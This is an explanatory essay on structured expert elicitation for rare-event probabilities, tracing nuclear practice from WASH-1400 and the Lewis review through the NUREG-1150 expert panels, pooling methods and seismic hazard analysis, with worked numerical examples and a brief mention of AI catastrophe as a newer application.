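# Structured expert elicitation of rare-event probabilities, from nuclear risk assessment to AI catastrophe

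## Why nuclear risk assessment asks experts for probabilities

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from several specialists. The organisers fix the questions beforehand, train the specialists to express their beliefs as numbers, record the reasons for each number and specify how the answers will be combined. Nuclear regulators have used it since the 1980s for accidents that have never happened, or have happened too rarely for their probability to be estimated from past cases. Researchers now ask specialists similar questions about AI catastrophe, meaning a very large loss of life or of human control caused by AI.

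Officials were asking experts for such probabilities long before anyone had a procedure for it. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely this was and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted at the same time that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

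### How a risk assessment arrives at its number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists accident sequences, gives each a frequency and a consequence, and adds them up. In one sequence, a large pipe bursts and the reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at a few percent of the operating level. That is enough to melt the core if the emergency pumps fail to bring in more water. Whether much radioactivity then reaches the public depends on the containment building.

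Analysts draw this as an event tree, which starts from the burst and splits at each safety system according to whether it works. To find the chance that the emergency cooling fails, they draw a fault tree, which works back from that failure to the pump faults, valve faults and operator errors that could cause it. In an invented example, such a pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails in 1 of 100 bursts, so this sequence melts the core once in a million reactor-years. If the containment fails in 1 of 10 such melts, a large release follows once in 10 million reactor-years. Adding up the frequencies of all sequences that seriously damage the fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

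The 1 in 100 has to be the chance that the pumps fail given that the pipe has already burst. An earthquake strong enough to break the pipe might also knock out the pumps, and in that case the pumps' ordinary failure rate would be far too low. Engineers call these common cause failures, and their probabilities are hard to estimate.

Some inputs to a nuclear risk assessment come from operating records, because valves stick and pumps fail to start often enough to be counted. Large reactor pipes hardly ever burst, and in the early 1970s no commercial reactor of the usual American type had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of operation. By the usual statistical rule, that record excludes, with 95% confidence, only melting rates above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. Any claim that the rate is much lower has to rest on modelling and judgment.

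### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

That was the position of the engineers on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took sixty people three years and about four million dollars. His team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, some 300 times lower than the clean record alone could establish. For the probabilities of accidents that harm the public, the team gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

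According to Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement*, WASH-1400 was the first study to make extensive use of experts' judgments. The study used them informally. Where the team had no failure data for a component, it borrowed data from similar equipment, built a simplified model, or fell back on engineering opinion.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included both past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, the failure to quantify common causes, and some statistical procedures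 that they thought were wrong. They also complained that a reader could hardly follow any single calculation through the study, which had made outside review very difficult. One member, Frank von Hippel, objected in a footnote to the factor of 300 itself, on grounds that better statistics would not address, because he doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

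The finding on error bounds seems fairly robust. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* largely defends the study and argues that its average figure was most likely twelve times too pessimistic, but still finds the error bars too small by a factor of 13. The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

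Lewis and colleagues still did not reject the use of expert judgment. They pointed to horse racing, where the starting odds are the subjective probabilities of an experienced crowd and match the results remarkably well over the long run. But bettors learn the result of every race, while experts who estimate the probability of rare accidents rarely get such feedback. The study they reviewed had no systematic method for eliciting judgments, and the practice spread without one. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick's *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, a review of five areas of PRA practice, found that most applications relied on the experts' common sense, with little help from anyone trained in eliciting probabilities. The NRC first used a formal protocol in the mid-1980s, with the expert panels of its severe-accident study, NUREG-1150.

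### What an expert's probability is, and how often it misleads

If a thumbtack tossed 1,000 times lands point up 420 times, the probability that it lands point up is near 0.42. But nobody can run the same reactor through the same year 1,000 times to estimate the probability of an accident. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) argue in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a literature review for the NRC, that such questions call for subjective probability, which is one person's degree of belief that something will happen, given what that person knows. An interviewer can measure it by asking the person to choose between bets. For example, a meteorologist might choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 white balls. If she prefers the urn, her probability of rain is below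 one half. The interviewer changes the mix until she no longer cares which bet she gets, and the share of red balls is then her probability of rain. On this view, there is no true probability for her to get wrong, and two experts can disagree without either having reasoned badly.

Comparing bets using an urn probably works less well for very rare events. Few people could say whether they would rather bet on a pipe bursting or on drawing the one red ball from among a million white ones, and fewer still would change their answer if there were ten million white balls.

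An expert's uncertainty about the pipe has two parts. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation. Even if she knew that the pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years on average, she could not say when the next burst will come. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, in this case about the average itself, and more evidence could reduce it. Experts usually express epistemic uncertainty in quantiles, which are values that the unknown quantity falls below with a stated probability. If her 5% quantile for the burst frequency is once in 100,000 reactor-years and her 95% quantile is once in 1,000, she is 90% sure that the frequency lies between the two.

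How much to trust such a range depends on the expert's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. The evidence that Winkler and colleagues collected is mostly discouraging. In one study, ten experts gave 90% ranges for eight reliability figures in space systems, which the analyst could check but the experts could not. If the experts were well calibrated, about 8 of the 80 ranges would have missed the true value, but 35 did. The experts were overconfident in the technical sense, meaning that their ranges were too narrow for what they knew.

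An older experiment on graduate business students bears even more directly on rare events. One group was asked for ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time, and their ranges missed it 46% of the time. Another group was asked for ranges that should have missed only 0.2% of the time, and theirs missed 40% of the time. Asking for a more extreme quantile had barely widened the ranges. The students were answering almanac questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to engineers, but the pattern is a concern for any method that depends on the far ends of distributions.

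Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated on some tasks. Across 17,514 forecasts of rain or snow in Chicago, the stated probabilities matched the outcomes almost perfectly. The forecasters make this kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. But when another researcher asked forecasters for full distributions of temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, 30% of the outcomes fell in ranges that should have contained only 2%. Good calibration seems to depend more on practice at a particular task than on the person, and nobody gets repeated feedback on forecasts of core melts.

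Training helps somewhat. People do better when they have to list reasons against their own answer, and feedback reduces the gap between their confidence and their accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. The usual advice is to ask for the extremes of a distribution before the middle, because an expert who starts from a best guess may not move far enough from it. Winkler and colleagues repeat that advice, though one of the experiments they review found better calibration when people gave the central values first.

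Analysts also use decomposition, splitting a hard question into simpler ones and combining the answers with a model, as in the pipe sequence above. In a European exercise, eight teams assessed the same backup water system at a French reactor, and their highest failure estimate was 25 times the lowest. The ratio rose to 36 after the teams compared their qualitative analyses but still used their own fault trees. It fell to 9 when they used a common fault tree, and to nearly 1 when they also used common data. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the teams had split up the problem. Their final agreement does not show that the answer was right, because the exercise had no known true value to compare it with.

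### What the NRC will and will not accept

*Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (NUREG-1563; Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) gives the NRC staff's view of expert elicitation, as guidance for the nuclear waste repository that the US Department of Energy planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department had to predict how the site would behave for thousands of years, and the staff had already objected that the department was using elicited opinion in place of data.

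Kotra and colleagues distinguish expert judgment, expert elicitation and peer review, which are easily confused. Expert judgment is what a specialist believes based on reasoning and experience. It is used throughout technical work, mostly without being stated. Expert elicitation is a formal, structured and documented process for obtaining such judgments, usually from several people. Peer review asks specialists whether an existing piece of work is sound. The engineers who settled on a failure rate for Rasmussen exercised expert judgment, and the Lewis group reviewed the result, but none of them conducted an elicitation.

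In an elicitation, subject-matter experts supply the probabilities. A "normative" expert, trained in statistics and in eliciting probabilities, runs the sessions, and a generalist who knows how the project will use the answers helps to frame the questions. They define the objective, choose the experts, split up the problem, and give everyone the same background material. They then train the experts, question each one in private, show each the results, and allow revisions. Finally, they combine the judgments if the analysis needs a single answer, and document the whole process. The staff suggest considering elicitation when data are not reasonably obtainable, when the uncertainty is large and matters to the decision, when more than one model fits the data, or when someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough.

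The guidance warns that elicitation is no acceptable substitute for analysis based on adequate data, where such data are reasonably available or obtainable. Goossens and Cooke rule out polling experts on the speed of light, which physicists have measured, or on the existence of God, where there are no experts in the relevant sense. The method suits quantities that nobody can measure in practice but that related theory and measurements can inform, such as how poisonous a substance is to humans when it has been tested only on animals. The guidance also warns that a sound process does not guarantee acceptance of its result. A licensing board could follow every step of a well-run elicitation and still give the conclusion little weight. However, a visibly flawed process will damage a conclusion that might have been correct.

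### Combining two experts who disagree

Suppose that, after a well-run elicitation, one expert puts the yearly probability of some accident at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. Aggregation combines their judgments into one, and there is more than one respectable way to do it.

The arithmetic pool averages the probabilities, which gives (0.001 + 0.0000001) / 2, or about 5 in 10,000. The geometric pool averages their logarithms. For two experts, this is the same as taking the square root of the product, which gives √(0.001 × 0.0000001) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The two results differ by a factor of 50, even though the experts' answers are the same. If the regulator's limit were 1 in 10,000, the plant would fail under the arithmetic pool and pass under the geometric pool.

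The higher answer largely determines the arithmetic pool. If the second expert's answer changed from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a trillion, the arithmetic pool would hardly change, but the geometric pool would drop to about 1 in 30 million. The gap widens when more experts give the low answer. With nine experts at 1 in 10 million and one at 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic pool is about 1 in 10,000 and the geometric pool about 1 in 4 million.

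Arithmetic pooling makes sense if one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which, because an even chance of facing a risk of 1 in 1,000 amounts to a risk of 5 in 10,000. Geometric pooling is more natural if both are roughly estimating the same quantity and could be off by factors of ten in either direction. For rare catastrophes the first case often seems closer, since experts tend to disagree about whether some mechanism exists at all, but that is a judgment about the experts and can't be derived from the formula. Some analysts weight experts by their past performance on questions with known answers. Kotra and colleagues prescribe no formula, but they expect that a careful process will often make equal weights the most suitable choice.

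These are all mechanical rules that an analyst can apply without the experts present. In behavioral aggregation, the experts instead meet, explain their reasoning and try to reach a shared judgment. Our two experts might discover that the first had assumed an old pump design and the second a new one, which averaging their estimates would not have revealed. But a forceful or senior member may sway the others. Goossens and Cooke, who themselves work on mathematical methods, cite a review in which simple averaging did better than both group discussion and elaborate formulas. Kotra and colleagues think the gains from well-structured discussion may outweigh the risk of a false consensus. They still expect some disagreement to remain after the meeting, so an analyst would still need a mechanical rule, and they want each expert's own judgment and reasons recorded even when the group is unanimous.

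## The NUREG-1150 expert panels on severe reactor accidents

NUREG-1150 was the NRC's successor to the Reactor Safety Study. It estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants: Surry, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom, Grand Gulf and Zion. Sandia National Laboratories did most of the work. Reviewers had faulted the earlier study for error bounds that were far too narrow, so the NRC wanted NUREG-1150 to estimate the uncertainty in the risk as well as the risk itself.

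Much of that uncertainty concerns what happens after the fuel starts to melt. Engineers can't count how often molten fuel breaks through the bottom of a reactor vessel, and in the 1980s their computer models gave conflicting results. The NRC therefore asked panels of specialists for probability distributions. It had to do so twice because reviewers objected strongly to the first attempt.

### The 1987 draft and its critics

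The NRC published a first draft in February 1987 and sent it to about 850 people and organisations. It received 55 letters totalling about 800 pages. Three committees also reviewed the draft. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory led a group of five that reviewed only the uncertainty analysis. The group included Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the 1975 study. William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, led a group of fourteen that reviewed the whole draft. Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory led the third group, for the American Nuclear Society.

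In the final volume of *Severe Accident Risks*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff paraphrased the criticisms and answered them one by one. The four main complaints were about the use of experts, outdated information, calculations that nobody could follow, and poor presentation of the results. Critics thought the elicitation procedure lacked rigour and had produced judgments with little basis. They wanted experts to stay within their own fields, to come from all parts of the nuclear industry, and to have more say over which questions they answered.

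Critics also objected that the draft team had represented each uncertain quantity by a few discrete values, often with heavy weight on the most extreme ones. The staff accepted that this could bias the results and switched to continuous distributions.

The staff did not concede a different complaint, that the uncertainty could hardly have grown after a dozen years of research. They answered that the 1975 team had rigorously calculated only the uncertainty in component failure rates and had set the rest by coarse judgment. The staff were probably right, given how narrow the 1975 error bounds had been. A range can widen because it accounts more fully for uncertainty that was already there.

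The team then repeated the elicitation with seven new panels. Decision analysts, social psychologists and statisticians helped design and review the procedure. A second draft followed in June 1989 and the final report around the start of 1991.

### Ten steps and three meetings

Harper, Breeding and colleagues documented the In-Vessel panel's work in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*. The panel's nine members were specialists on what happens inside the reactor vessel during a meltdown. The report lists ten steps in the elicitation process: selecting the issues, selecting the experts, training them, presenting the issues, giving the experts time for their own analyses, discussing those analyses, eliciting the probabilities, recombining and aggregating them, letting the panel review the result, and documenting everything. The NRC's 1996 guidance for Yucca Mountain divides much the same process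 into nine steps.

The study had far too many uncertain inputs to ask the experts about each one, so the team looked for uncertain issues that could greatly change the risk. It also included some that the safety community was debating, even if they probably mattered little, to check whether that was true, and others that had been handled badly in the first draft. The experts could add or remove issues, though everyone knew that time and money were short. Five of the panels ended up with 31 issues in total, including six for the In-Vessel panel.

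The team asked utilities, reactor manufacturers, laboratories, consulting firms and government agencies to nominate experts. It wanted people who had published, done hands-on work or managed research on the issues. It also meant to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings, but did not fully succeed, because the field was small and most people who understood the issues worked for organizations with an interest in the results. The In-Vessel panel included employees of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, the utilities' research institute, the NRC and Sandia itself. Harper and colleagues concede that they could not satisfy every criterion for every issue.

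Each panel met three times, starting with a half-day training session. Stephen Hora of the University of Hawaii trained the In-Vessel panel. He explained how the study would use the experts' answers, because some of the engineers were uneasy about the exercise. He had them practise stating a distribution both by assigning probabilities to given intervals and by naming the values that match given probabilities. The session also covered common biases, such as holding too closely to a first guess, overestimating rare events, and deferring to a dominant colleague.

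The experts took home a quiz of 16 assessment tasks and discussed the results the next morning. Most of them had given ranges that were too narrow. The quiz was meant to get them to correct for this later. It is hard to know whether they did, because the real questions had no known answers.

The second meeting followed immediately, to save on travel. Analysts who knew the plants presented each issue, with the relevant reports and a suggested decomposition. They usually left out suggested probabilities so that the experts would not start from someone else's numbers. The experts could change the decomposition or build their own, and the presentations led to lively arguments about how to split up the problems.

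The experts then had two or three months to study the issues. Some ran new computer calculations or wrote what amounted to short reports. At the third meeting they presented their work to each other, and many revised it after hearing the others. A specialist in probability elicitation and an analyst who knew how the issue affected the risk then interviewed each expert, usually alone, for about two hours. They asked for the reasoning behind each number and checked that the numbers were consistent. Each expert received the written account to correct, and the team treated silence as approval. The final volumes name the experts but identify their individual answers only by letter.

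### Why every expert counted equally

The team averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. For each possible value of the unknown quantity, it averaged the experts' probabilities that the quantity was no larger than that value. This is the arithmetic pool from the previous section, applied to a whole distribution.

The choice follows from what the team wanted to measure. Harper and colleagues write that NUREG-1150 aimed to give "an unbiased picture of uncertainty in risk", not to find a best estimate or reduce uncertainty. They describe the most plausible assumptions as those that a randomly chosen expert would be most likely to accept. If the goal is to measure the range of opinion among specialists, giving one of them less weight removes part of that range. Harper and colleagues add that experts are sometimes wrong, and that the true risk could lie outside the whole range.

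Hora introduced the panel to mathematical calibration, which means testing experts on questions with known answers and adjusting their distributions or weights accordingly, but the project did not attempt it. Suitable questions would have been hard to write, because only one large American power reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, had melted a substantial part of its core, and everyone on the panel knew that accident well. However, the team could have used results from laboratory experiments that the experts had not yet seen. Without such a test, a reader cannot distinguish an expert who understands the subject better from one who is only more confident, and averaging gives both the same weight.

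### Would the pipe burst before the vessel?

The panel's first issue concerned an accident in a pressurized water reactor, the kind at Surry, Sequoyah and Zion. In these reactors, a thick pipe called the hot leg carries hot water from the reactor vessel to the steam generators. A smaller pipe, the surge line, connects the hot leg to the tank that controls the pressure. In the accident, the steam generators have boiled dry, no fresh water is coming in, and the reactor is still at its full pressure of about 2,500 pounds per square inch. As the core melts, very hot steam flows through the pipes and weakens them.

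Either a pipe bursts first, or the molten core breaks through the bottom of the vessel while the pressure is still high. A burst pipe is better for the public because it releases the pressure. When the molten core later breaks through, it drops from the vessel instead of spraying into the containment building, where it could heat the air enough to threaten the walls. The experts had to estimate the probability that one of two pipes, the hot leg or the surge line, would fail first.

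Three members of the panel answered. Expert A relied mainly on computer simulations of Surry that he had run. He reduced the problem to how hot the pipes would get and how likely they were to fail at that temperature. He gave a 10% chance that the hottest section would stay at or below 900 kelvin (about 630°C), a 20% chance that it would stay at or below 1,000 kelvin, and a 50% chance for 1,200. He estimated that the chance of failure was 0% at 900 kelvin, 50% at 1,000, 90% at 1,100 and 100% at 1,200.

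Combining the two gives a distribution over a probability. Expert A was 20% sure that the pipe would be no hotter than 1,000 kelvin, the temperature at which it has an even chance of failing. He was therefore 20% sure that the failure probability was at most one half. By the same reasoning, he was 50% sure that failure was certain. As a check, he had also estimated the overall probability directly, at 67 to 75%. The mean of his distribution is about 77%, so the decomposition hardly changed his estimate.

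Expert B estimated how long the vessel would last after the core lost its water, how long the pipes would spend at a temperature where steel slowly stretches and tears, and how long they could survive it. His median for the vessel was 120 minutes. If it lasted that long, he expected the surge line to spend about 20 minutes at 1,100 kelvin and to fail after about 6 of those minutes. If the vessel failed much sooner, the pipes would never get hot enough. Combining his distributions gave a 65% chance that the surge line would fail before the vessel.

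Expert B initially set the critical temperature at 1,200 kelvin, but lowered it to 1,100 during the discussion, after Expert A proposed that six minutes at 1,000 kelvin would be enough. Defenders of group discussion hope for this kind of revision.

Expert C relied mainly on simulations of Ringhals 3 in Sweden and Seabrook in New Hampshire, made with a different computer code. He split the problem first by how much of the zirconium around the fuel would react with steam, because the reaction gives off heat, and then by how long the vessel would hold after the core slumped to the bottom. This gave seven combinations, each with a median failure probability between 75% and 99%. He took the probabilities of the combinations from the panel's answers to two other issues.

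| | Chance that a pipe never fails first | Chance that a pipe always fails first | Mean probability of failing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 50% | 77% |
| Expert B | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Expert C | about 0% | 20% | 87% |
| Aggregate | 14% | 44% | 76% |

The means in the table come from joining the published points of each distribution with straight lines. Expert B's row looks odd because he believed that, given the physics, the pipe either always bursts first in this kind of accident or never does. His 65% was his confidence that it always does, so all of his uncertainty was epistemic.

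Harper and colleagues write that the probability of a burst pipe is approximately 99%. That figure matches the median of the aggregate distribution, but the mean, which averages over everything the experts thought possible, is only about 76%. Using the mean instead of the median raises the probability that the vessel fails first in such an accident from about 1% to about 24%.

The experts also considered an accident in which the seals of the main coolant pumps leak early and the pressure drops. Expert A gave a 50% chance that a burst pipe was impossible and thought it unlikely otherwise. Expert B gave a burst a 0.3% chance, and Expert C gave it none. Almost all of the small probability in the average therefore came from Expert A, who based his answer on a single simulation and said he would feel more secure with others. Expert B used the same simulation because he had no other evidence for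 this case, yet equal weighting counts their answers as separate opinions.

### From the panels to the risk results

To work out the combined effect of many such distributions, NUREG-1150 used Latin hypercube sampling, a way of choosing combinations of inputs for repeated runs of a model. If the analysts have time for 100 runs, for example, they divide the distribution of each uncertain input into 100 slices of equal probability and draw one value from each slice. They then shuffle each input's values and assign one to each run. The sample covers the full range of each input, including its extremes, which a purely random draw of 100 values might miss.

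About 14 of the 100 runs would use a hot leg failure probability of zero, about 44 would use one, and the rest would use values in between. Each run combines that value with one value for each other uncertain input and calculates a single risk figure through the event trees. The spread of the 100 figures is the uncertainty in the risk.

Shuffling works well only if the inputs are independent, and Expert C had pointed out that his were not. A core that oxidises a lot of zirconium also heats the pipes more, so a run should not combine heavy oxidation with cool pipes. The team calculated a correlation of 0.43 between his answer and the panel's answer on hydrogen, which the same reaction produces. Experts A and B had not included any such link, so averaging their answers with his reduced the correlation to 0.06.

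Some critics would have preferred to run the model with optimistic, central and pessimistic assumptions. The NRC staff replied that this would not show how likely it was for all the pessimistic assumptions to be true at once. Their own approach required thousands of runs, and the detailed computer codes for radioactive releases were too slow for that. The team used those codes for perhaps 10 or 20 calculations per plant and filled in the rest with simple equations fitted to the results. It included uncertainty about the weather but left out most other uncertainty about what happens once radioactivity is outside the plant.

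For Surry, the final estimate of the core damage frequency from failures inside the plant was about 40 per million reactor-years, with a 90% range from about 7 to 130. For Peach Bottom, it was about 4.5 per million, with a range from roughly 0.33 to 13. The upper end is about 20 times the lower end for Surry and nearly 40 times for Peach Bottom. These ranges are hard to compare with the 1975 study's factor of five in either direction, because that factor applied to accidents that harm the public.

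Zion's estimate was much higher, at about 3.4 in 10,000. One kind of accident, in which the pumps lose their cooling water and their seals fail, made up 85% of the total. The plant's owner agreed to improve the water supply, the seals and the operating procedures, which the analysts expected to lower the estimate to about 5 in 100,000. The case for fixing the pumps depended mostly on how that accident compared with the others, so a risk assessment can be useful in this way even if its total is wrong by a large factor.

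### Whether experts should quantify what nobody has measured

Some critics of the 1987 draft had argued that when little or no data exist for a variable, experts should not guess at its distribution, and the analysts should leave it out of the uncertainty analysis.

The staff agreed that experts should not simply guess, but replied that it is also inappropriate to exclude an issue because data are scarce, since "it is often the paucity of data" that makes an issue an important source of uncertainty. The logic seems right, even if one doubts the particular numbers. The model still needs a value for the variable, and leaving the variable out of the uncertainty analysis means fixing it at one number, as if it were known exactly.

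In 1987 Sandia pressurised a scale model of a concrete containment until it failed. Organisations from several countries had predicted the pressure and place of failure, and only one prediction came close. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff used this example to argue that experts are needed even where data exist, because someone has to work out why the calculations differed and what the test implies for a real plant. But the test also gives a reason to doubt expert predictions, since it is one of the few cases in which specialists in this field could compare theirs with the outcome.

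The NRC asked Kouts to chair a new committee on the second draft. Kastenberg and LeSage, who had led the other two reviews of the first draft, both joined it, as did Rasmussen. Taylor (1990), the agency's executive director, passed its findings on to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. The committee thought the new elicitation was much better than the old one and wanted the report published. It preferred formal elicitation to the usual alternative, in which the analysts make the same judgments informally and often leave no record of them. It considered both methods less defensible than a validated computer model or an experiment, and it worried that a second set of experts might have given different answers.

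The committee's example for that worry was Peach Bottom. If molten fuel spreads across the containment floor there, it may reach the steel shell and melt through it. Nearly all the experts thought either that the shell would almost always fail or that it would almost never fail. Melt-through accounted for about 90% of the deaths that the study calculated for the plant. In a hypothetical panel of three pessimists and two optimists, the average probability of failure would be about 60%. Replacing one pessimist with an optimist would lower it to about 40%, even with no new evidence. The committee noticed the same sensitivity to a single expert in the study's earthquake estimates.

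The committee was also unhappy with the hot leg analysis, because it could not see how the team had combined one full distribution with two conditional statements and so could not judge the result. The volume by Harper and colleagues, published four months later, makes the arithmetic clear, including the treatment of Expert B's 65% as a choice between always and never. It doesn't resolve the committee's other concern, that the experiments and calculations behind all three answers were weak.

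Several of the committee's criticisms concerned how the team decided when to consult experts and when to use tests or calculations. The experts disagreed sharply about how the pump seals would fail, although a laboratory could test the seals. The team accepted a judgment that equipment would fail 70 to 80% of the time above its rated temperature, without first calculating how hot the equipment would get. Experts had also judged how containments fail when pressure builds up over hours. When the project staff later needed answers for pressure that builds up over seconds, they extended those judgments without going back to the panel.

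The committee also found too many analysts on the panels and too few people with practical engineering experience. The workload was sometimes excessive, and many experts had to supply several thousand numbers with written reasons. No one is likely to think carefully about each of that many probabilities. The committee doubted that anyone would repeat an elicitation on this scale for several years, though it thought smaller ones on single issues were practical.

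### What the accident record can check

A fleet of 100 reactors, roughly the American number, accumulates 3,000 reactor-years in thirty years. If the core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is 3,000 × 0.00005 = 0.15. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of having none is e<sup>−0.15</sup>, or 0.86. If the true rate is ten times higher, the expected number is 1.5 and the probability of having none is still 0.22. Thirty years without an accident would therefore be only about four times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. To exclude rates above 5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to run for about 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years, without an accident.

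An accident is more informative than a year without one, because accidents are very unlikely if the estimates are right. The Kouts committee called Three Mile Island in effect a confirmation of the 1975 study, because it had rated accidents of this type as the most probable. That is fair for the type of accident but not for the frequency. American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, and at the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2.5%.

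Worldwide, power reactors had run for around 20,000 reactor-years by the mid-2020s, and five large ones had suffered major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. At a rate of 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number is one. The chance of five or more would be about 1 in 270, which looks like strong evidence that the rate is too low for the world's reactors.

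But the same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they are not independent. Counting them as one accident leaves three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The comparison is then suggestive at most. NUREG-1150's estimates were also for five particular American plants. Chernobyl had a very different design, and the figures quoted above for Surry and Peach Bottom cover only failures that start inside the plant, which excludes a tsunami. The estimate for Zion before its repairs was about 75 times the estimate for Peach Bottom, so a few high-risk plants could produce most of the world's accidents even if the figures for the safer ones were correct.

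These points are reasonable, but if there is a reason not to count every accident, no record could ever count against the estimates. Some of the reasons are also admissions that the models were incomplete, and people who live near a plant need protection from floods as much as from broken pumps. The Kouts committee had already noted in 1990 that the study did not cover sabotage or accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down or at low power, and that it largely ignored cases in which operators misread the situation and make it worse. The committee pointed out that bad decisions in the control room had contributed to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

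None of these comparisons tests the expert panels much. Only one of the seven panels dealt with how often core damage occurs, and that part of the study relied largely on operating records. The other six assessed what happens once an accident is under way, such as whether a pipe bursts before the vessel does. A count of meltdowns provides almost no evidence about those answers. Checking them would take experiments on the pipes, seals and containments, or a detailed reconstruction of each accident that occurs.

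## Two earthquake studies that disagreed, and the SSHAC procedure

The Kouts committee worried that a second set of experts might have answered NUREG-1150's questions differently. The NRC had already arranged something close to such a comparison for earthquakes. The US Geological Survey had advised the agency that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen again there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The NRC therefore paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at the 69 reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and it recommended that the industry make its own estimate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the utilities, did so for 56 of the same sites. According to Kotra and colleagues, the two teams used essentially the same data but got significantly different results.

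### From an earthquake map to a yearly frequency

Both teams carried out a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often per year the shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) set out the calculation in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. It developed from a method that one of them, Allin Cornell, published in 1968.

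The analyst first maps the sources of future earthquakes. In coastal California, many of these are known faults. In most of the eastern United States, geologists can't say which faults cause the earthquakes, so the analyst draws areas on the map to stand in for the faults and assumes, as a simplification, that an earthquake is equally likely anywhere within each area.

The analyst then estimates a recurrence rate for each source. The usual rule is log₁₀ N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. The constant a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. With b = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are a tenth as common as those of magnitude 5 or more. The analyst also chooses a maximum magnitude for each source. Most eastern earthquakes on record are small, so analysts estimate the rate of large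 ones mainly by extrapolating from the small ones.

A ground-motion model then predicts the shaking at the site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. The prediction includes scatter, because two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a site quite differently. In an invented example, the model predicts a typical peak acceleration of 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, for a magnitude 6 earthquake 50 km away. If the natural logarithm of the acceleration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 12% of such earthquakes produce more than 0.2 g and about 1% produce more than 0.4 g.

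The analyst then adds everything up:

λ(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> ν<sub>i</sub> ∬ P(A ≥ x | m, r) f<sub>i</sub>(m) f<sub>i</sub>(r) dm dr

Here λ(x) is the yearly frequency of shaking of at least x, and ν<sub>i</sub> is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i above some minimum size, such as magnitude 5. The two functions f<sub>i</sub> describe how the magnitudes m and distances r of these earthquakes are distributed. P is the ground-motion model's probability that the shaking A reaches x. The formula multiplies each source's earthquake rate by the fraction of its earthquakes that cause shaking of at least x at the site, and sums over the sources.

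Suppose one source produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every 20 years, and 1 in 500 of them shakes the site at 0.2 g or more. That source gives the site a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of shaking that strong. A second source produces such an earthquake every 100 years, and 1 in 200 of them reaches 0.2 g at the site, which adds 1 in 20,000. The total is 1.5 in 10,000 per year, or about once in 6,700 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives a hazard curve for the site.

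The result is sensitive to the ground-motion model. If a second expert thinks that the magnitude 6 earthquake in the example typically produces 0.2 g instead of 0.1 g, the share exceeding 0.2 g rises from 12% to 50%, and the share exceeding 0.4 g rises from 1% to 12%. Doubling the typical shaking therefore multiplies the first frequency by about four and the second by about twelve. An error in the ground-motion model can also distort the contributions of many sources at once, whereas an error about a single fault distorts only that fault's contribution.

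### How a logic tree holds rival theories

Seismologists often disagree about the map, the maximum magnitudes and the ground-motion model. An analyst can keep the alternatives in a logic tree, which splits at each disputed choice. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each split add up to one.

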